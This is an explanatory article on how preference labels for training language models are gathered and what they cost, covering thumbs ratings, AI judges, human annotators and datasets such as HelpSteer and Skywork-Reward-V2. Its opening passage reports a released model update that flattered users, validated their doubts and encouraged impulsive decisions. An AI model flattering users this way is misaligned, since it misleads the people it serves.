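Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The small group seemed to like the new version.

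This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery with a thumbs up in the ratings used for training, they will probably do the same in the test. The test would then repeat the error in the training ratings, much as Anthropic's two reward models could share a mistake.

Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, gave any warning. Some said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't looking for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers from users than to a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

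The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback from real use helped expose the problem within days, although the same general kind of feedback had contributed to it.

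OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them. In a written comment, a user can say whether she liked an answer because it solved her problem or because it praised her, which a thumbs-up doesn't show.

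The company still considers thumbs useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests that developers could use thumbs more safely by having paid annotators review the answers that got a thumbs-down. In the earlier example, a million answers would bring 8,000 of these. One careful comparison for each, at $1.30, would cost about $10,400 in total, or several times that if the annotators have to check facts. The sample would still miss every confident error that pleased the user, so the developer would need to add some randomly chosen conversations, including ones that got a thumbs-up.

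## AI labels: what a fixed budget buys

For about a cent, a language model will judge any pair of answers a developer sends it, whereas chatbot users rate only the answers they choose to rate. AI labels are the obvious substitute for hired annotators in everyday comparisons, and several experiments have measured what a developer loses by switching.

### How a model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The developer gives the judge model instructions, the original text, two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The developer then takes the model's probabilities of continuing with "1" and with "2" and rescales them to add up to one, giving, for example, 0.6 and 0.4. A reward model can train directly on these numbers, which contain more information than a bare choice.

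The order of the answers affects an AI judge's verdict. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to Google's PaLM 2 twice, swapping the answers the second time. The smallest version picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. In those cases the largest version nearly always favoured the answer it saw first, while the smaller ones favoured the second. The researchers therefore averaged the two scores. If a judge gives a summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average of 0.6 slightly favours that summary.

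The judge can also write a short explanation before it chooses. With the best instructions for each task, this raised agreement with human labels by one or two percentage points on summaries and helpful replies.

The rest of this section examines a study of human and AI data by Banerjee and colleagues. They had the open model Qwen-3-32B vote 32 times on each pair, with the answers in random order. They used the majority vote as the label and discarded ties. On average, 92% of votes agreed with the majority on helpfulness pairs, and 88% did on pairs of summaries.

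Repeated votes from one model help less than votes from different people. The voting rule in the first section assumes independent mistakes, but a model that misinterprets a post once will probably misinterpret it again. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled explanations instead of using the single most likely one, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect the added randomness produced worse explanations, and averaging evidently didn't make up for that.

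The votes also account for nearly the whole cost. Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on their helpfulness data, less than $16 of it on writing the conversations and answers. If the total covers all 32 votes on each pair, as it appears to, each vote cost about $0.0003. Using two votes per pair, one for each order of the answers, would have cut the cost per pair from a cent to less than a tenth of a cent, but the labels would have been somewhat noisier.

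### From Constitutional AI to a price per label

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced training an assistant on AI preferences. The researchers collected no human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply it. They wanted to get rid of the evasive replies that Anthropic's earlier assistant gave, and to be able to change the assistant's objectives without collecting new human labels.

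Anthropic's reward model used a mixture of human and AI preferences, so the project didn't show which kind was better. Lee and colleagues tested that directly. They took existing pairs from OpenAI's summary project and Anthropic's assistant data and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2. Each reward model then trained a small chat or summarising model, and people judged the results:

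| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Trained with AI labels | Trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no clear preference on summaries or helpful replies. Some of the improvement over the starting model came from longer answers. Correcting for length lowered the summary win rates to 59% and 61%, but the gap between the models trained on AI and human labels stayed the same.

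This is strong evidence for AI labels, because people judged the outcome and little besides the labels differed. It covers only fairly easy material, though. Lee and colleagues also note that their judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another. But they kept only pairs on which the annotator was very confident, so the comparison overstates how well the judge does.

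The reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels, with 79% against 74% on summaries and 76% against 68% on helpful replies. But the language models trained with them were no better. A developer who compares labels only by reward model accuracy may therefore pay for a difference that doesn't carry over to the final model.

Lee and colleagues also estimated the price of each kind of label, without buying any human labels. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, and a post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would have cost $0.67. They based the price of an AI label on GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 had done the labelling. Reading 830 tokens twice and writing a 61-token explanation each time would have cost $0.06, which made the human label about 11 times as expensive.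 By 2026, Banerjee and colleagues could write a conversation, generate two answers and collect 32 votes for $0.0102.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large public dataset of AI feedback, with an overall score for each answer and separate scores for particular qualities. A reward model trained only on this dataset matched human preferences 66.8% of the time on average across several benchmarks, over six percentage points better than the open reward models it was compared with.

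### The same money, spent two ways

Lee and colleagues gave both sides the same number of labels, which leaves out the main attraction of AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues gave both sides the same amount of money:

| Budget | Human samples, at $1.30 | AI helpfulness pairs, at $0.0102 | AI summary pairs, at $0.0194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
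| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They also tested $200, $300 and $400. The $13,000 tier was only for human data, to see whether it would catch up eventually.

The researchers made the AI data by having an open model with 8 billion parameters play randomly chosen characters and write their requests to an assistant or their Reddit-style posts. The same model then wrote two answers to each request or two summaries of each post, and Qwen-3-32B chose between them. The researchers discarded about half of the raw output, partly because the model repeated a few stock phrases whatever character it played. The main human datasets were HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and, for summaries, the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project.

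The researchers trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each source, again first by imitation and then by DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, a different AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answers with reference answers from existing human datasets. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo got worse, and its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Models trained on up to $1,000 of human-labelled HelpSteer3 data changed little. At $13,000, human data beat the best AI result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

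On summaries, most of the gain from AI labels came from the first $100 spent. Human labels never did as well as AI labels. Llama's best win rate was 72% with AI labels and 59% with $13,000 of human labels.

Qwen could already summarise fairly well before any of this training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human summary comparisons | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
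| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who had stopped after spending $3,900 would have ended up with a worse model than they started with. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has, and that it takes more data to improve that skill.

AI data stopped helping long before the budget was spent. The researchers attribute this to the data's narrow origin, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. They also found that as Olmo's helpfulness declined, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Developers can count such answers throughout training as a warning sign without paying for a judge, although a steady share doesn't guarantee that training is going well.

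### Mixing the two

A developer might hope to get the best of both by splitting the budget. If a share α of the money goes to human data, the ratio of human to AI samples is

α / (1 − α) × (price of an AI sample / price of a human sample).

AI helpfulness pairs are roughly 130 times cheaper than human ones, so spending 90% of the budget on human data and 10% on AI data still buys about 14 AI pairs for every human pair. The two counts are nearly equal only at a 99/1 split. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested splits from 95/5 to 99/1, each with a total budget of $13,000.

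On average, no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both the 72% from AI data and the 59% from human data. Even the 99/1 split contained $130 of AI data, which should have been enough on its own for most of the gain, so adding almost $12,900 of human data seems to have made the model worse.

Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels on summaries. But both experiments only pooled the two kinds of labels. Neither tested using a few human labels to guide the AI judge, which the next section covers.

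### Would another price change the result?

The $1.30 price comes from a red-teaming project. Anthropic researchers reported paying its crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, depending on whether one uses the paper or the released data. That is about $1.30 to $1.55 each. The workers had to invent attacks and write several messages, whereas an annotator comparing finished answers mainly reads. The job could take more or less time than a comparison, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

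Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the overall pattern stayed the same, so moderate errors in their estimate don't matter. But they only changed the cost assigned to each result. They didn't buy labels at different prices, so the test can't show whether better-paid annotators would have produced a better model.

The range is also narrow. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put human labels at $0.50 to $1.00 per example, and judgements by three lawyers would cost about $25. A simple calculation covers more of the possible prices. If $400 of AI data does as well as N human samples, human data is competitive only below

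$400 / N

per sample. If N is 10,000, that is four cents. The true N may be lower, because the researchers tested nothing between 769 and 10,000 human samples on helpfulness. But even if 2,000 samples were enough, the price would have to be under 20 cents, which at four minutes per comparison pays $3 an hour. No reasonable wage would make human data the better purchase on a small budget.

Within the range tested, even free human data would have left all three models below their best results with AI data on summaries, so price doesn't explain the gap. The reason must be the data themselves or how the researchers measured success.

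They left out the cost of training, which seems reasonable. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per training example for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The upper figure would add about 3% to the price of a helpfulness pair labeled by AI and almost nothing to the price of one labeled by a person.

### An AI judge for AI-trained models

A more serious worry is that AI models both labelled the training data and judged the results. Qwen-3-32B and gpt-oss-20b come from different companies, but they may well share biases that people don't have. A model trained on one AI model's labels could then score higher with another without being more useful to people.

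Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, it agreed with one author 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. The authors' low agreement on summaries also makes their labels a weak standard for checking the judge on that task.

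Even a precise agreement rate wouldn't show which side the judge's errors favour. Suppose people disagree with the judge on 28% of summary comparisons. If the errors are evenly split, they cancel out and the win rate is right. But if only the judge prefers the trained model's summary in 20.5% of comparisons, and only the judge prefers the reference in 7.5%, people would give the model a win rate 13 points lower than the judge does. That equals Llama's whole advantage from AI data on summaries, so a bias of this size could explain the advantage if it affected only models trained on AI data.

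AI judges' tendency to favour long answers can't explain the results on helpfulness, because the models trained on AI data wrote short ones, averaging 82 tokens against 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3. On summaries, the judge's instructions worked against long answers by making conciseness and correct format minimum requirements. They also gave no weight to the poster's tone. The models trained on AI data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens. Those trained on human comparisons averaged 213, so some of their losses may reflect a failure to stop writing.

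The researchers could test for bias by having people compare the best human-trained and AI-trained models directly. At $1.30 each, 400 comparisons would cost $520, or 4% of the $13,000 tier. Lee and colleagues did use human evaluators, which is some reassurance, but they found a tie, whereas Banerjee and colleagues found a clear advantage for AI data on summaries.

The answers may explain that difference. Lee and colleagues changed only the labels on existing pairs, while Banerjee and colleagues compared whole datasets. Their AI data contained answers from a fairly recent chat model, whereas the human summary data contained answers from models of 2020. Since every model began by imitating the chosen answers, one side simply had better examples to copy. The AI conversations also matched Anthropic's data, the source of the helpfulness test, in length and format, while HelpSteer3 samples were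 almost six times as long. (The researchers report that Anthropic's own training data still did worse than HelpSteer3, so a match in format isn't enough.)

An obvious next experiment is to have people label some of the AI-written pairs. If a model trained on those pairs is equally good, the advantage came from the answers rather than the AI labels, and a developer could combine cheap modern answers with human labels.

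The researchers ran each configuration only twice, but both runs gave nearly the same curves. They used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Using larger models, training all the weights or using a stronger generator could change the point at which AI data stops helping. The case for AI data is still strong for a team with a few hundred dollars and a small model to train on everyday tasks, though there is much weaker evidence that human labels for summaries are inherently worse.

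### Pairs that need no judge

If judging makes up nearly all the cost of AI data, the next way to save money is to do without the judge. For mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer or run the code, so a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem form a preference pair. Someone has to write each problem and its check only once.

Problems have to be of the right difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes k attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer is

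1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, four attempts per problem will produce both a correct and an incorrect answer, and so a preference pair, for about 75% of problems. If the chance is 99%, only about 4% of problems yield a pair. A developer therefore needs harder problems as the model improves. Checking the final answer also doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear.

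Another method works even when nobody can check the answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) assume that a larger model usually gives a better answer than a smaller one from the same family. They mark the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, without looking at either.

Their comparison was Tülu 3, an open training recipe that collects answers from strong models for 271,000 prompts and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter model to be trained. They replaced all the answers with those of two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters:

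| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, source of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 3B, source of the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| The 8B model before preference training | 57.2 |
| After training on Tülu 3's preference data | 63.0 |
| After training on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |

The trained model performed much better than both models it had learned from. This is possible because DPO teaches the model the difference between the two answers in each pair. In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. They used pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers reduced its number of headings to 4.4. Training on the pairs taught it to use more headings and raised the number to 81, far more than anyone would want, with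 nearly every word a heading.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let a and b be the cosines of that angle for a stronger and a weaker teacher. Training a student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, and the part of this movement that points towards the truth is

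a − b.

This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is better than both. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. In many dimensions, those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops in time. A language model is much more complicated than the model in the proof, so the proof shows why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

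Model size was a decent substitute for the judge. GPT-4o's labels matched those based on model size on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same average benchmark score, 62.9. These results don't show that people would agree, because most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or code, and the chat benchmark uses an AI judge.

The method works only if the gap between the two answers is large enough, about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and widening it further brought no more gain. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the trained model worse than it was before training, possibly because training then lowers the probability of answers better than its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that data from single pairs of models raised average benchmark scores by only 0.1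 to 0.8% in four settings and slightly lowered them in another. Using answers from several pairs of models helped somewhat.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a more practical success with delta learning. Training this open reasoning model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. Using the same answers as the chosen half of preference pairs, with much weaker answers as the rejected half, improved it on a wide range of benchmarks. Delta learning can therefore improve a model with answers that are no longer worth imitating. But it can only teach the differences between a strong model and a weak one, so a company that wants a drier tone or more cautious medical advice still has to specify that.

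### Writing the standard down once

A constitution or a rubric can specify it. A constitution applies to all requests, while a rubric, like the tax adviser's list described earlier, usually covers only one. People do the difficult work of writing either one once, and a model then applies it as often as needed. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, using the same kind of AI judge that first replaced human preference labels.

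The cost per label is

H / n + c,

where H is the cost of writing the standard, n the number of labels it produces and c the cost of one AI judgement. Suppose that a lawyer spends 40 hours on a set of principles at $125 an hour, which comes to $5,000. With 1,000 labels at a cent each, a label costs $5.01. With 100,000, it costs six cents. A rubric for a single request spreads its cost over fewer answers, but it can be much shorter.

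Principles, like rubrics, stay usable when the model changes. If the developer later wants something different, it can edit a sentence in the principles and relabel all the data.

Lee and colleagues tried a related approach that removes the stored labels. An AI judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with a judge of the same size. The developer has to run the judge throughout training but never has to collect new labels.

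A judge may not apply the written standard as intended. When Lee and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with detailed criteria, the judge's agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpful replies. A developer therefore still needs some human labels to check how the judge applies the rules, and has to repeat the check after switching judges. Lee and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass its biases on to models trained on its labels. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

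### What the annotators were there to do

Whether an AI judge is good enough depends on why the developer asked people for their judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for human annotators, and the case for replacing them is different for each role.

Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT largely did this, since the screening test selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers. Replacing annotators in this role is a practical matter, because the designers have little reason to keep contractors if an AI judge matches the designers' choices more often. Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral.

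Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the designers don't know. If the question is whether a medicine's dosage is correct, an AI judge can replace a pharmacist only if it is at least as reliable on dosages. Agreement with ordinary annotators wouldn't show that, and 32 votes from one model provide little more evidence than one vote.

The evidence can also concern what a community thinks, for example whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable. Coyne argues that developers should then record how opinion divides instead of keeping only the majority's view. An AI judge's repeated votes don't measure this division. If 55 people in 100 prefer the short answer about necklaces from the first section, a judge may still choose it 30 times out of 32, because its votes vary with its own randomness and not with people's tastes. Banerjee and colleagues told their helpfulness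 judge to give the ranking "that the majority of humans would give". In Coyne's terms, this asks for evidence about the public's preferences, and two of the paper's authors are a poor sample of the public.

Finally, annotators may have some authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer has to accept their decisions even when it disagrees. An AI judge could predict every vote and still lack that authority, because it depends on who is deciding. A developer can preserve some of the group's authority by letting a representative group write the principles and a model apply them, as a variant called Collective Constitutional AI does.

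Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for separate qualities, each designed for the role that suits it. He acknowledges that this leaves open how much weight each process should have in training. Separate processes would also cost more than a single one, although cheap AI labels for style could free up money for pharmacists and public panels.

The argument from authority doesn't apply to some existing labelling jobs. The 20 or so crowdworkers who made most of Anthropic's early comparisons represented only themselves, and OpenAI's labellers stood in for its researchers, so replacing either group with a model would have taken no decision away from the public. Coyne's example of a question that calls for authority is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He thinks the public should have a say in this even though who won is a matter of fact.

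## Skywork-Reward-V2: a few human labels guiding many automatic ones

Developers can combine human and AI labels by paying people to judge only the pairs where their judgement matters most. To do this, they have to work out which pairs those are and how to get more use out of each human label.

### Small datasets, closely checked

The chipmaker NVIDIA bought fewer labels and checked them more closely. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. About 1,000 annotators from Scale AI rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three's helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. On average, each answer had 3.41 raters.

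At least two people at Scale then reviewed every annotation, and Scale removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers kept only the three most similar annotations, and dropped a prompt if those three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after clearer instructions and more checks, and to 0.79 after the last filter. Some of this rise is artificial, because only the three most similar votes were kept. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so the kept votes would agree perfectly.

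The reward model's score is better evidence of quality. Trained on HelpSteer2, Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The same model scored 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant's data and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer models, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

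In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for 40,476 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but could not use language models.

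These labels must have been expensive. An average pair, with the conversation before it, has about 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) and takes about four minutes to read. If each annotator needed another minute to choose and write the justification, three votes at $20 an hour would cost $5 per pair, or about $200,000 for the dataset. The total would double if NVIDIA again discarded half of the annotations, and it would be higher still if specialists earned more than $20 an hour, as they probably did.

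Adding more of these careful labels didn't always help. A reward model trained on the 8,063 multilingual pairs alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test with many misleading differences in style, while one trained on all 40,476 pairs scored 78.5%. The researchers found that the English pairs had taught the model to favour longer answers. A model trained only on the code pairs did badly on coding tests, probably because annotators had been told to reward comments and good style, while the tests measured only correctness. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still trains on the dataset and reuses its validation pairs as a test.

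### Ratings against comparisons

The first section gave reasons to expect comparisons to be more consistent than ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparisons also train better reward models. Annotators first rated both answers in a HelpSteer2 pair, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, so the researchers had both kinds of label for the same answers.

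After filtering, 7,118 comparisons remained. The researchers dropped a comparison if even its three most similar scores were too far apart. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where a negative number favours the first answer, the three most similar scores would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the comparison would be dropped. The researchers also left out the 22% of comparisons whose average score rounded to zero.

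| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, using strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |
| The same, with an adjustment to the final weights | 94.1% |

To use the strength of a preference, they multiplied the usual loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

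−m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one, so the strong preference has three times the weight in training. Llama 2's margin, which goes inside the sigmoid, did no better here than ignoring preference strength.

With 2,985 test pairs, the margin of error is about a percentage point, so ratings and comparisons essentially tied. But they contain different information, because when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Collecting both adds fairly little cost, since the annotator has already read the answers. However, rating the answers first may have made the comparisons more careful, so comparisons collected alone could be worse.

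### Predicting which pairs need a person

The research institute Ai2 tried to predict where human labels would help most. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs that both GPT-4 and crowdworkers had labelled. Because each pair had both a human and an AI label, the researchers could build many versions of the dataset, each using human labels for a different selection of pairs and AI labels for the rest.

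They trained a reward model on each version and recorded its RewardBench score. They also counted how many of the pairs with human labels had certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. A quadratic regression then learned to predict the score from these counts. As an invented example with only one characteristic, the formula might be

predicted score = 70 + 6x − 2x²,

where x is the number of complicated prompts, in thousands, that people label. The score peaks at 74.5 when x is 1.5, so the developer should send 1,500 of these pairs to people and the rest to the AI judge. With a formula like this, the researchers could compare thousands of possible mixtures without training a reward model on each, and use the one with the highest predicted score.

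The best mixture of human and AI labels for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of pairs and outperformed the all-human dataset. Miranda reports similar patterns on HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, but the article doesn't include the size of the gain or a comparison with AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests, perhaps because simple requests don't need a person and very complex ones are just as hard for people as for AI.

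RewardBench is a questionable measure of this result. Wang and colleagues found that part of it uses GPT-4's choices as the correct answers and seems to give higher scores to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. This could raise the score of a mixture with 63% GPT-4 labels. The researchers also trained their predictor to raise RewardBench scores, so a different mixture might do best on a different test.

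Every pair used to train the predictor needs a human label, so the developer spends money before saving any. At the $1.30 per label used earlier, 10,000 training labels cost $13,000. If people label only 37% of later pairs, the developer saves an average of about $0.81 per pair and recovers that cost after roughly 16,000 new pairs. This estimate also assumes that the predictor still works on new prompts and newer models.

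### Eight rounds of relabelling

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million already labeled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. A language model had written at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The researchers trained reward models on many popular public datasets. The best single dataset gave an average of 69.4 points on seven benchmarks, while all the datasets together gave 68.9, so simply adding more pairs did not help.

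They therefore relabelled the pairs in eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair in a pool of unverified pairs. They record the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs. They also write a short guideline for judging that pair.
2. People verify the labels and descriptions of a small number of pairs, which the researchers call gold data.
3. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, called silver data, and test it on the gold data.
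4. For each gold pair, they fetch similar pairs from the pool, and fetch more if the reward model got the gold pair wrong.
5. Several language models vote on each fetched pair after seeing up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. The fetched pairs then join the silver data.

The number of pairs fetched in step 4 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. It is

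k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up.

| Chosen answer's lead in score | p | 8(1 − p) | Pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | not used | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |

Because the rule rounds up, even a pair that the model predicts confidently and correctly brings in one more pair. Suppose the reward model gets a quarter of 10,000 gold pairs wrong, and each pair it gets right brings in two more on average. The 2,500 errors then bring in 20,000 pairs, and the 7,500 correct predictions bring in 15,000.

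The search for similar pairs uses the conversation and the descriptions but not the two answers. If the model does badly on medical questions, the search will find more of them. It is less suited to an error that depends on the answers, such as a preference for bullet points on every subject. Liu and colleagues later thought it might be better to have language models describe how the two answers differ and use those descriptions to choose pairs for people to label, but this would have cost too much for millions of pairs.

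### Filtering the other 39 million

The eight rounds covered about a million pairs. For the rest, the researchers used two filters that needed no further human labels. The first kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the eight rounds agreed with it. Otherwise, the AI judges relabelled the pair, again with human-verified examples to refer to.

For the second filter, Skywork-Reward-V2 trained another reward model only on the gold data. A pair passed if this gold model agreed with its existing label and either the best reward model or the AI judges did too. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling. The final dataset contained 26 million pairs.

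To test the filtering, the researchers had people judge a sample of pairs. They agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models together had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. The gold model alone reached 84% and 88%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the human-verified data. If the 86% holds for the whole dataset, people would still disagree with about 3.6 million of its labels.

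The researchers also tried adding pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the labels reversed. This raised the average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. The best earlier open model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that reversing labels usually worked worse than removing the pairs. The most reliable method removed a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. On one safety dataset, the trained chat model's answers scored an average of 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removing these pairs, and 3.2 after reversing their labels.

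The two results are compatible if Skywork's reversals were more accurate. In the voting model from the first section, a label's value grows with (2p − 1)², where p is now the chance that the label is right. This factor is 0.04 when p is 60% and 0.71 when p is 92%, so the more reliable label is worth almost 18 times as much. Public reward models may not be reliable enough to reverse labels safely. The studies also trained different kinds of model, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

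### What the human labels cost

Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the gold data over roughly nine months, verifying about 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but the weekly figures suggest far fewer:

| Pairs | Basis | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $0.70 |
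|---|---|---|---|
| 78,000 | 2,000 a week for 39 weeks | $7,800 | $54,600 |
| 117,000 | 3,000 a week for 39 weeks | $11,700 | $81,900 |
| 500,000 | Stated upper limit | $50,000 | $350,000 |

Even at 3,000 a week, verifying 500,000 pairs would take more than three years, so the true number was probably closer to 100,000. The researchers recommend roughly that many gold pairs to others.

If the cheapest pairs were also the quickest, the rate was $36 an hour for those pairs ($0.10 for 10 seconds) and $8.40 an hour for the most expensive ones ($0.70 for 5 minutes). The annotators may then have earned least on the pairs that needed the most thought. The paper doesn't say how price related to time, so the real hourly rates could be quite different.

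A person can read only about 40 words in ten seconds. Annotators could work this fast partly because language models had already checked many of the answers to objective questions. For some of the cheapest human labels, annotators may therefore have done little more than approve a model's verdict.

The cost of the human labels excludes the work of several of the paper's authors, who labelled pairs without pay. It also excludes training the annotators, writing the instructions, running the language models and training the reward models. Other people had already paid for the 40 million original pairs.

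The automatic labels may well have cost more than the human ones. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.05 per silver label and $0.01 per pair in the final filtering. At those prices, a million silver labels would cost $50,000 and filtering 39 million pairs would cost $390,000. These are round figures for planning, and the paper doesn't report the actual cost.

The sample budget also contains a mistake. It divides $50,000 between 50,000 gold labels at $0.50, 500,000 silver labels at $0.05, and the filtering of several million more pairs, but the labels alone use up the whole budget. A developer could instead spend $25,000 on the 50,000 gold labels, $10,000 on 200,000 silver labels, and $15,000 on filtering 1.5 million pairs.

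### How much the human labels helped

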